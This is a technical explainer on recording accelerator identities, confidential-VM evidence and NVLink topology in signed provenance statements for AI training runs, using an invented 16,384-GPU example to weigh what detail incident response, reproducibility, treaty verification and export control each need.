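# Recording accelerator identity and cluster topology in model training provenance

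## Provenance statements, attested hardware and the example run

A provenance statement for a trained model is a signed document that records which code, data and machines were used to produce a particular file of weights, and when. The practice comes from software supply-chain security. A company that ships a program can also publish a signed account of the source code and build service behind it, and customers can compare that account with what they expected before they install the program. Training a model resembles a long software build. A cluster of processors runs code on datasets for weeks and produces a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training.

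Hardware is the newer part of a provenance statement. Most of the arithmetic in training happens on GPUs (graphics processing units, or accelerators). Recent data-centre GPUs and server processors have factory-installed keys that they can use to sign claims about which chip they are and what firmware they run. A developer can therefore support claims about its machines with signatures from the machines themselves.

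### The statement and its signer

The usual container for a provenance record is the in-toto statement, which comes from an open framework for signed claims about software. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which is a list of artifacts, and a predicate, which is a claim about them. The subject identifies each artifact by its digest, a short string that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single weight in the checkpoint, the digest no longer matches. File names are optional because software that reads the statement matches subjects only by digest. A checkpoint that a cluster writes as many files can have one entry per file. The predicateType field holds a URI for the kind of claim, so a program can distinguish a build record from other kinds, such as a vulnerability scan.

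The signature sits in an outer wrapper called the envelope, and the signing key identifies who makes the claim. For a model, the signer would normally be the developer or the platform on which the developer trains. A valid signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

For build records the most widely known predicate comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification that goes by its initials. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November of that year; it is backwards compatible with version 1.1, and the provenance predicate is still at "v1", since its name changes only with an incompatible revision. In outline, SLSA provenance looks like this:

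```
subject                    the checkpoint, by digest
predicateType              the URI for SLSA provenance v1
predicate
  buildDefinition          the inputs to the build
    buildType              the template for this kind of build
    externalParameters     settings that a user of the platform chose
    internalParameters     settings that the platform itself chose
    resolvedDependencies   input artifacts, such as code, with digests
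  runDetails               facts about this one execution
    builder
      id                   a URI for the build platform
      builderDependencies  artifacts behind the platform's own machinery
      version              versions of the platform's components
    metadata               a run identifier, start time and finish time
    byproducts             other files to keep, such as logs
```

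SLSA defines the "build platform" as everything that a reader has to trust to run the build faithfully and to record it, including the hardware and the people who run the service. At the lowest SLSA level, the only predicate entries a producer must fill in are the build type, the external parameters and the builder's identifier.

SLSA was written for ordinary software, but others have already applied its format to machine learning. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning artifacts, cites Google's Model Transparency initiative, which proposes to apply SLSA and the signing tool Sigstore to the machine-learning life cycle.

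### How remote attestation proceeds

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check what a machine is and what software it started with. (Software engineers also call a signed in-toto statement an "attestation", but its signer is an organisation or its build service, not a chip.) *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common vocabulary.

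In the form of the exchange most relevant here, the checking party first sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it will not use again. The machine gathers claims about itself, such as its firmware version and digests of the software it loaded at start-up, adds the nonce, and signs everything with a key that its ordinary software cannot access. The signed bundle is the evidence. Because nobody could have guessed the nonce beforehand, the signature must have been made after the nonce was sent, so a developer cannot pass off old evidence as current.

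The guarantee is somewhat rough because a machine may have recorded the values at boot and signed them much later, and the nonce would not show the delay. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values still hold.

The evidence then goes to a verifier. To judge it, the verifier needs an endorsement, typically a manufacturer's certificate that ties the signing key to a genuine chip, and reference values, which are the measurements that the manufacturer or software publisher regards as good. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values under a policy that its owner has set, and signs its judgement, called the attestation result. The relying party, which is the person or system that wanted the judgement, reads the result and decides what to do. It does not have to deal with every chip maker's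 formats and keys, but it does have to trust the verifier.

Intel (2026) documents a working version for servers with GPUs. Client software on the server collects evidence from the main processor and the GPU driver and submits both together. Intel checks the processor's evidence and, by default, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values for drivers and firmware. Intel then returns one signed token. If a request covers several GPUs, the token contains a single overall pass or fail result and a separate entry for each GPU with its chip model, driver version, firmware version, debug status and a device identifier. One request can cover at most eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and it advises customers to build in retries.

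An eight-GPU server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, one whose parts each produce their own evidence. A lead component collects the other parts' evidence and adds its own about how the parts fit together. Their examples are a multi-slot router and a group of such routers that operates as one. A training cluster could follow the same pattern, but someone would have to build its lead component. *Atlas* (2025), a provenance framework for machine-learning pipelines that relies on trusted hardware, lists attestation across several training nodes as future work.

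### The parts of a cluster

The smallest relevant unit is the GPU, which has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package. A node is one server. A typical node built with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs has two main processors, eight GPUs and several network adapters. The test machine in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) had two 84-core AMD processors and eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each. A general-purpose link called PCIe connects the processors to the GPUs inside the node.

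The GPUs also exchange data directly over NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster link, through chips called NVSwitches. An NVLink domain is the set of GPUs that can reach one another this way. In a typical H100 node, the domain is the whole node, with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. In NVIDIA's newer NVL72 products, the domain covers a whole rack and spans many servers. For the GB300 version, VentureBeat gives NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU and 130 terabytes per second for the rack, which works out to 72 GPUs in one domain. The same hardware can therefore have quite different numbers of nodes and NVLink domains.

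Traffic leaving an NVLink domain goes through network adapters to a wider InfiniBand or Ethernet network, where tiers of switches connect the nodes. GPUs constantly exchange partial results during training, and engineers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside an NVLink domain because the wider network is slower. Cluster topology means which GPUs share a node or an NVLink domain and how the nodes connect to one another.

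### What confidential hardware protects

Evidence about a server would be of little use if its administrator could swap the software right after the server signed that evidence. Confidential computing reduces this risk. A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer that runs on a physical server under a controlling program, the hypervisor, which can normally read and change everything inside the VM. In a confidential VM, the processor prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, detects any attempt to substitute or replay memory pages, and signs a report on the image that the VM started from. Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

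The guarantees do not stop the hypervisor from shutting the VM down, and some information still leaks through timing and shared caches. The report identifies the software image but does not show that it is safe, so an image with a backdoor still gets an accurate measurement. The design also assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not carry out invasive attacks on the silicon or the memory bus. That assumption suits a cloud customer worried about a rogue administrator, but it suits training provenance less well, because the developer whose claims outsiders doubt may also own the building.

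A GPU in confidential mode extends the protected area to the accelerator. Gu and colleagues explain that the mode needs a confidential VM because the GPU driver runs there. When the GPU starts, the driver and a small processor on the GPU perform a handshake and agree on a secret, from which they derive session keys. They then encrypt their traffic, since an attacker could tap or alter the PCIe link. On the H100, according to NVIDIA, data crosses through an encrypted staging buffer in shared memory, and the driver encrypts and signs commands and GPU programs before they leave the VM. A firewall on the GPU blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory.

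Outsiders know less about this mode than about confidential VMs. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu and colleagues pieced together much of their account from patents, the open parts of the driver and intercepted calls. They could test only one GPU at a time because their server did not support the multi-GPU configuration at the time.

Data in H100 memory is not encrypted and is protected only by access control. Sources disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 introduces memory encryption, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe weights as encrypted in Blackwell memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that neither H100 nor Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, because the overhead on every access would be prohibitive. None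 of these claims is based on a test of Blackwell memory. The 2025 paper found no cloud provider offering a B100 in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security. The dispute mainly affects the secrecy of the weights, and a record of which chips took part in training does not depend on it.

For eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which places all eight GPUs and the four switches inside one confidential VM and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink. On a server with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10 to 13% for training, all of it from encrypted communication between GPUs, and 1 to 3% for well-configured inference.

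Neither technology protects the network between nodes. Asad and colleagues place it outside the trust boundary and rely on ordinary software encryption to protect it. Asad and Grunseid exclude cross-node transfers from their measurements, so their training figure does not show the overhead on a large cluster.

### The example run

The worked example throughout is an invented training run by an invented developer. The cluster has 2,048 nodes, each with eight H100-class GPUs and four NVSwitches, for a total of 16,384 GPUs and 8,192 NVSwitches. Each node runs one confidential VM in Protected PCIe mode. The run lasts 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours if every GPU works the whole time. It ends in one final checkpoint, whose digest is the subject of the provenance statement. With a service like Intel's, a single pass over the cluster takes 2,048 requests at eight GPUs per request.

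If the developer signs a statement that says only "trained on our cluster", nobody outside the company can check it. Outsiders can check a list of all 16,384 GPUs with the evidence for each, but the list also gives them an inventory of the developer's fleet.

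## What a hardware record is for, and how much detail each use needs

A record can be more specific than "trained on our cluster" without listing every GPU. It can start with the hardware class, meaning the GPU model and perhaps its firmware version, then add the number of machines, an identity for each node, and finally an identity for each GPU. Each added level lets outsiders answer more questions but also reveals more about the fleet, so a developer should work out which questions it expects before choosing a level.

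### The case for recording no device identity

Most people who use a model want to know whether the file they downloaded is the one the developer released, and whether anyone tampered with it. A list of GPUs does not help them check either. One SLSA guiding principle is "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer studies a build platform once and decides how far to trust its provenance signing key. Software can then check each artifact's signature automatically, so the manual work does not grow with the number of artifacts. Since SLSA counts hardware as part of the platform, a user who trusts the platform has already accepted its GPUs.

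SLSA also advises platforms to give consumers only a few simple settings to check, because consumers need some idea of what a good value looks like. The same reasoning applies to serial numbers, since a user of the example checkpoint has no list of expected GPUs to compare with the 16,384 in the record.

Under SLSA, how finely to divide a platform into separate identities is a judgement call that depends on whom consumers trust. GitHub-hosted build machines can share one identity because consumers see them all as GitHub. A customer-supplied machine may need its own because some consumers will not trust it. By this reasoning, a cluster with one operator can have one identity, however many GPUs it contains.

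The argument is strong for ordinary users, but it assumes the developer is honest. SLSA does not cover producers who deliberately deceive, and a treaty inspector or export-control officer may suspect the developer of doing so. The developer's own engineers also need more detail, because when something breaks they have to find the faulty part inside the platform.

### Incident response

Suppose a manufacturer announces that one version of its GPU firmware lets an attacker alter a running job. Every GPU with that version has the flaw, so the developer can find the affected checkpoints from the GPU model, the firmware version and the dates of each run, without identifying individual GPUs. If the developer updated the example cluster in stages during the 54 days, the record only needs to add a date range for each version.

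Flaws in security hardware are common enough to plan for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers can patch some firmware, but they usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon or in code in read-only memory. Such a flaw casts doubt on every checkpoint trained on the affected chip model, and recording more detail than the chip model would not shorten the list of those checkpoints.

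A revoked key, by contrast, concerns one device. If someone has extracted a GPU's private key, a signature from that key no longer shows that the GPU took part. A reader can discount the evidence from that GPU and keep the evidence from the other 16,383 if the record identifies each device. If the record gives only a count, nobody can tell whether the revoked GPU was in the run, so every checkpoint from the fleet is in doubt. Node-level identity is enough when the revoked key belongs to a server's main processor.

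The developer can run both searches on its own files. SLSA provenance can record such data as internal parameters, which exist mainly for debugging, incident response and vulnerability management. Consumers do not have to verify them.

### Faulty accelerators

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Training then continues with the wrong value as if it were correct.

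Data from three large fleets give a rough idea of how often silent data corruption happens. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3 to it, and cites events every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) ran a detector on ByteDance's production training jobs. The detector compares calculations that should agree and repeats suspicious ones when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%.

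At ByteDance's rate, the example run would have about 11 incidents on eight GPUs. At Google's rate, it would have four to eight incidents. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs at Meta, which implies six or seven interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days. The fleets use different chips and different ways of detecting faults, and Meta's figure covers only corruption that stopped the job. Still, all three figures suggest that we should expect several incidents in a run of this size.

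Most of them would pass unnoticed. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Zheng and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance's fleet, describe ten runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint. In six, the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) jumped sharply at steps that varied from run to run, and in the other four nothing unusual happened. A software bug would normally cause trouble at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected hardware and took the affected nodes offline to look for a defective GPU.

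These faults stay with the device, so recording only a count or a hardware class is not enough. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it first occurred, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a reboot and failed again a month later.

Testing GPUs before the run can miss most faults. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines that had already passed screening. Among the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. Standard error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Attestation would probably miss the faults too, because it checks a chip's identity and firmware, not its arithmetic.

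A developer may therefore learn that a GPU is defective months after a run ends. The developer then has to find every run that used the GPU and the dates it was used. Within a run, GPUs combine their results at every training step, so one wrong value from one GPU can reach the shared weights and every later checkpoint. For a fault that visibly affects one step in 10,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that at least ten checkpoints are polluted.

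It is less clear how much damage a polluted checkpoint has. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, which a model uses to decide which earlier words matter to the current one, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A loss curve is therefore a poor guide to which errors matter.

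The experiment by Xia and colleagues was harsher than normal operation in that it corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of steps, but milder in that it modelled temporary errors, whereas ByteDance's faults kept returning. There is less evidence from machines with real defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used nodes flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet, and *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* found that the effect of corruption depends strongly on how stable the training already is. A developer that finds a faulty GPU in its records would still have to rerun part of the training to learn whether the fault mattered.

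### Reproducing a run

Repeating a training run with the same code and data may still produce different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

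Training involves a vast number of sums whose results depend on the order of addition, and the network influences that order. When GPUs add up their results, the communication software chooses a method based on the connections between them, and it may choose a different method if a network adapter fails. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network topologies and found that the topology alone produced non-trivial differences in the loss.

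The number of GPUs also matters, because training software divides the work differently at different scales. In the same study, switching from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

With enough care, engineers can get identical results down to the last bit. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the implementation of each operation, the division of work among GPUs and the order of communication. Zheng and colleagues report that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%.

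A replay doesn't require the original GPUs' serial numbers, because healthy GPUs given identical work return identical results, so different GPUs can be used. The record does have to give the number of GPUs, their layout and their model, since software for one model may not behave identically on another. Labels such as "node 17, GPU 3" are sufficient for the layout. Because nodes fail and engineers replace them, a run of 54 days will have several layouts, each with its own dates.

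### Compute thresholds and treaty verification

Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a rough proxy for how capable and how risky a model may be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the EU AI Act as an example of policy that focuses on training FLOP. A regulator that trusts the developer's figures can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP from just the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the hours of use, without knowing which individual GPUs were used.

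Chip identities become useful when the regulator does not trust the developer. Scher and Thiergart imagine two rival states that have agreed to limit large training runs. Each would keep a register of its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would visit data centres to look for a random sample of the registered chips. Each data centre would also record what its chips did. Inspectors would check those records, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a forbidden run.

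Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper, develop this idea into six layers of verification, each meant to catch violations largely on its own:

- security features in the chips themselves
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

In the chip-based layer, the hardware signs a certificate for each job that shows which code and data produced the result. The certificate can also give the GPU-hours used, which makes it hard to hide a job by withholding its certificate. Suppose inspectors know the example developer owns 20,000 GPUs, and the developer says all of them ran for the full 54 days. The developer must account for 25.9 million GPU-hours. The certificate for the example run covers 21.2 million, so the developer must produce certificates for the other 4.7 million.

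The developer could get around this by connecting extra GPUs that do not run the certificate software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the processor in charge of the cluster list every chip's identity in the certificate, so that inspectors can spot additions and omissions. Alternatively, each chip could refuse to work with any chip that does not present a certificate signed by the inspectors, which would probably make a full list in the record unnecessary.

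The chip-based layer also depends most on the security of the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. Power sensors could check total computing without device keys, though they too need more research. A list of GPU identities would therefore be only part of the evidence for a treaty, and states might be able to verify compliance without it.

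*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra hardware that would let the public record contain much less detail. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that can see the data and instructions going in and out. These processors would sign claims about their own chips and combine them into a single claim, for example that a model used less than a stated number of FLOP. A reader would not learn the exact total or which chips took part.

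The same hardware could support the broader claim that nobody has trained a model above the limit on a particular set of chips. That claim does need chip identities, because the reader has to know which chips are in the set. Petrie and colleagues say that a secure version would require solving several technical problems, and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### A tenant checking a cloud

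A company that rents a cluster may want to confirm that it received the GPUs it paid for. It only has to check the hardware class and the count, but it needs device identifiers to verify the count. Without them, a dishonest provider that was 50 nodes short could try to present some nodes twice. A tenant on the example cluster could collect one token per node from a service like Intel's, confirm that the 2,048 tokens contain 16,384 different device identifiers, and keep only the total.

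Those tokens do not show how fast the network is, but the tenant can test that by timing transfers between nodes. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest checking chips with doubtful specifications by comparing their performance with that of known devices.

### Showing that chips were lawfully acquired

The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker et al., 2025). A developer that has to show where its chips came from needs a record of each device's identity, because an official has to match each GPU to a specific sale. A count of H100s would not show whether any were smuggled.

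Official records to match against may not exist yet. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of AI chips. They propose a register, updated at every sale, in which operators list the chips they own and where they keep them. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so an inspector would not need to examine every device.

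Chips could also help confirm their own location. In one version, a chip exchanges signed messages with servers around the world, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server. This reveals only a general location, which may suit a developer that wants to keep its sites private. The method fails if someone copies the chip's private key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key but that outsiders do not know how well NVIDIA has protected it. In 2024 they thought secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away.

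A training record is poorly suited to detecting smuggled chips. It covers only the GPUs used in one run, and a developer with smuggled chips has a strong incentive to leave them out. An inventory of the whole fleet, which inspectors can compare with the machines in the building, is better evidence.

### The least detail for each use

The table gives the minimum detail each use needs, whether or not the developer publishes it. The developer's own staff or a single inspector may be the only people who need the information.

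| Use | Least detail that serves it |
|---|---|
| Checking a downloaded model | Identity of the build platform; no hardware detail |
| Flaw in a GPU model or firmware version | Hardware class, with firmware versions and dates |
| Revoked key | Device-level identity for a GPU; node-level identity for a server's main processor |
| Faulty accelerator | Device-level identity, with the dates each GPU took part |
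| Reproducing a run | Hardware class, count and layout, with anonymous labels |
| Compute threshold, trusted developer | Hardware class, count and hours of use |
| Compute limit, distrusted developer | Usually device-level identity for the inspector; possibly only a signed upper limit with new hardware |
| Tenant checking a cloud | Hardware class and count, with device identifiers during the check |
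| Lawful acquisition | Device-level identity, for the whole fleet or a random sample |

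## Collecting GPU and confidential-VM identities on one node

A developer that needs device-level identities has to collect them node by node. On the example cluster, the collecting software would normally run inside each node's confidential VM, because the GPU driver is there. It has to identify eight GPUs, four NVSwitches, the server's main processors and the VM. Some identifiers last as long as the hardware, while others change when engineers update firmware or restart the VM. If the developer mixes them up in the record, a reader may count one GPU twice or mistake a software image for a server.

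### The GPU's keys and certificates

NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. This Device Identity Key is unique to the GPU, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. A chain of certificates connects the key to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues recovered the chain for the H100 by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's attestation software and driver. It has five certificates:

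1. The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA's root authority, and trust in the others depends on it.
2. The model certificate belongs to an intermediate authority for the GPU model.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the authority that certifies individual GPUs.
4. The device identity certificate covers one GPU's fused key.
5. The attestation certificate covers the key that the same GPU uses to sign its reports.

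The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root when it checks the signatures. It also uses NVIDIA's status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than the fused key. At startup, it derives this key from the fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. The fused key signs the attestation key's certificate. An attestation key therefore belongs to one GPU with one set of measured firmware, and it should change whenever an update changes that firmware. NVIDIA typically ships some of the GPU's firmware with the driver, so a routine driver upgrade may change the key.

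Suppose the engineers upgrade the driver on day 20 of the example run and every GPU gets a new attestation key. The evidence for the run then contains 32,768 attestation keys but only 16,384 device identity certificates. A reader who counts keys would conclude that the cluster was twice its real size.

The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records and the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that the GPU runs at start-up. The verifier uses the version numbers to find the matching set of NVIDIA reference values.

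Start-up is a convenient time to collect all this. In confidential mode, according to NVIDIA (2025), the driver blocks all work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can mark it as ready after a successful check, but users can also do so by hand. Running a training job in confidential mode therefore doesn't prove that anyone attested the GPUs first, so the record needs to include the attestation evidence itself.

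### Claims that identify a GPU and claims that describe its class

Most readers will see a verifier's summary of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries for each GPU. Most are pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the nonce matched or whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

The ueid entry, or Universal Entity ID, identifies the device. In Intel's published sample token, it is a 48-digit number. The attestation-token standard requires a UEID to be permanent, but NVIDIA does not explain in its list how it computes the value. A cautious developer would collect the UEID before and after a firmware update on a test node to check that it stays the same.

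Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting another format for these summaries. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes it for confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An EAT, or Entity Attestation Token, is the standard container for signed claims about a device. The format has an optional claim, akpub, for the GPU's attestation public key. It has no separate ueid claim for the GPU, although the sample token includes a ueid inside an entry about firmware that matched NVIDIA's expected values. Developers who rely on this format should check that they receive the ueid, because akpub can change during a run.

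Other claims describe a class of GPU:

- hwmodel gives the chip design.
- The driver version and VBIOS version give the software and firmware releases.
- oemid gives the manufacturer.

All 16,384 GPUs in the example cluster could share the same values, so these claims reveal nothing about individual devices.

The chip design is also less specific than the product name. Intel supports the B200, but its sample token gives the model as "GB100". NVIDIA based the H100, the H200 and the reduced H800 and H20 on one design, the GH100, so hwmodel probably does not distinguish them. That would be a problem for a tenant who paid for H200s or an official enforcing export rules. The VBIOS version may help, since NVIDIA lists different minimum versions for the H20, the H800 and the H100/H200 pair.

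The driver also gives each GPU a UUID, which monitoring and scheduling software commonly uses. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims included the UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit it. The collecting software should store the UUID next to the ueid. Otherwise, an engineer who learns from a monitoring log that a GPU is defective may be unable to find that GPU in the provenance record.

### The server, the VM and the software

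The main processor's evidence describes the physical server, the particular VM, and the software that the VM started. Each can change independently of the others.

On an Intel server, the evidence is a signed report called a quote. Intel certifies the keys behind it with a certificate for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). This certificate contains the PPID, a value that identifies the processor or multi-processor platform. The PCK depends on the firmware's security version, so one server can have several PCK certificates over its life, but the PPID stays the same across firmware versions.

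PCK certificates for multi-processor servers also contain a platform instance ID. Kostal and colleagues define it as a 16-byte value that identifies one physical platform and that TDX generates when the platform is first set up. If the server is set up again, for example after a technician replaces a processor, the ID can change. Intel's sample token includes the platform instance ID but not the PPID, so a reader who wants the PPID needs the certificate from the original evidence.

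AMD's report contains a chip ID, a 64-byte value unique to the processor. The processor normally signs the report with its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret in the chip and the versions of its security firmware. Like the GPU's attestation key, the VCEK changes after a firmware update. AMD's certificate for each VCEK contains the chip ID, so a reader can connect the old and new keys to the same processor.

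A cloud provider can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD issues to the provider and the provider loads into its processors. A VLEK signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD processor in that provider's fleet, but not which one. The provider can also configure the firmware to fill the chip ID field with zeros. A tenant on the example cluster could then receive 2,048 valid AMD reports with no proof that they came from 2,048 different servers. The tenant would have to use the GPUs' identities to count the servers.

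The identity of the VM is separate from all of these. AMD's firmware generates a report ID for each VM, which lasts as long as the VM runs. On Azure, the draft profile's tpm_vmid claim contains the ID that Microsoft assigned to the VM. (Kostal and colleagues called it azurevm_vmid in their May 2026 version.) A provider can restart a VM on another server and keep its assigned ID. If that happens to one VM in the example run, the record will show one VM ID with two platforms and 16 GPUs, and the dates will show which eight GPUs were in use at a given time.

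Operators of a 54-day run should expect to restart VMs even if no hardware fails. As of August 2025, users of NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode had to shut down the VM and launch it again to change the encryption keys for CPU-to-GPU traffic. NVIDIA also warned that the counter that keeps each encrypted transfer distinct could run out, after which transfers fail and the application crashes. Operators need to collect new evidence after every restart because the old evidence describes a VM that no longer exists.

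Measurements identify the software. In TDX, a value called MRTD covers the VM's initial contents, and four other registers can record software that loads later. AMD's report has a launch measurement. If all 2,048 VMs start from the same image with the same settings, they should have the same launch measurement. This makes the software easy to check across the cluster, but it also means the launch measurement can't be used to distinguish nodes.

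### Which GPUs and switches are connected

A list of eight GPUs does not show that they share a node. In an H100 node, every GPU connects to all four NVSwitches. The GPUs and NVSwitches can both report their connections, so a verifier can compare the two sets of connections.

The comparison uses identifiers that NVIDIA calls physical data interfaces, or PDIs. The GPU claim x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis lists one GPU's interfaces to the switches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching entries, x-nvidia-switch-pdi for the switch's own identifier and x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis for its interfaces to GPUs. Each switch also has its own ueid, hardware model and certificate chain. The three PDI claims are optional, and NVIDIA added them in version 3.0.

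NVIDIA's tool for this check is the Protected PCIe verifier. It requires a system whose eight GPUs and four switches all belong to one tenant. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the order of work:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects evidence from the GPUs and has it verified, either on the node or by NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
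4. If the switches pass, it checks the topology.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready and shows the user the results.

That description does not include the rule for the topology check, but the claims suggest one. All eight GPUs should list the same four switches, those four should match the identifiers the switches report for themselves, and all four switches should list the same eight GPUs. If someone presented seven GPUs from node 17 and one from node 18, the one from node 18 would list that node's switches, and the check would fail.

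A reader who has only the claims cannot repeat all of this, because the GPU claims do not include the GPU's own PDI. The reader can match each switch by its identifier but cannot tell which of the eight GPU interfaces belongs to which ueid. The reader can still confirm that the eight GPUs report the same set of switches, which is enough to place them in the same NVLink domain but not to draw a full wiring diagram.

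NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows output from a node like those in the example cluster. The output ends with a table that marks five stages, from the first mode checks to the topology check, as successful. That table would be weak evidence in a provenance record, because the tool checks the topology locally and the results from NVIDIA's service cover only the individual devices. The developer should keep the GPU and switch evidence so that an outsider can repeat the topology check.

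In the same output, the tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. Each nonce shows that its group of reports is fresh, but neither connects the two groups. The record should contain both nonces, and the collecting software should sign or hash the two groups together.

Cloud verifiers are starting to support the same arrangement. Google Cloud has a type in its attestation interface specifically for eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches in Protected PCIe mode. (Hopper is the H100's generation.)

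### Joining the GPU evidence to the VM

At this point the developer may have valid reports from a VM and eight GPUs, but the reports could still come from different servers. Intel's client collects the VM and GPU evidence independently, so its token shows that each passed verification but does not by itself prove that the VM and GPUs are on the same machine.

The VM's software provides part of the evidence connecting the VM to its GPUs. A reader who has examined the image the VM booted, and knows that it collects reports only from the VM's own GPUs, has reason to believe that the VM and the GPUs belong together.

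The developer can make the connection explicit with a field in the processor's report. TDX reserves 64 bytes for data that the VM chooses, and AMD's report has a field of the same size. Kostal and colleagues mention that the TDX field can hold a nonce, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. On the example node, the collection could go as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce to the VM.
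2. The VM uses the nonce to get reports from the eight GPUs and four switches.
3. The VM computes one hash over the nonce and all 12 reports.
4. The VM asks the processor for a report with that hash in the reserved field.
5. The VM sends the verifier all 13 reports.

The processor's signature now covers that exact set of GPU and switch reports. If anyone later replaces one of them, the hash no longer matches. The method still relies on the VM's software to collect reports from local devices, and does not by itself rule out a report relayed from another machine.

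The draft by Kostal and colleagues gives verifiers a common format for reporting the result. A token in this format has separate parts for the TDX platform, the VM and each GPU, plus an overall status. The draft is informational and not an adopted standard. The July version replaced the May one and expires on 20 January 2027.

The most useful claim for a training record is ear_all_submods_bound. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown", and it shows whether the verifier could prove that all the parts in the token are bound to one another. The claim is optional, and the draft doesn't prescribe a method of proof, so "true" could mean different things from different verifiers. A training record should state which verifier produced the value and what it checked. If the claim is missing or "unknown", a reader should treat the GPU and VM evidence as separate.

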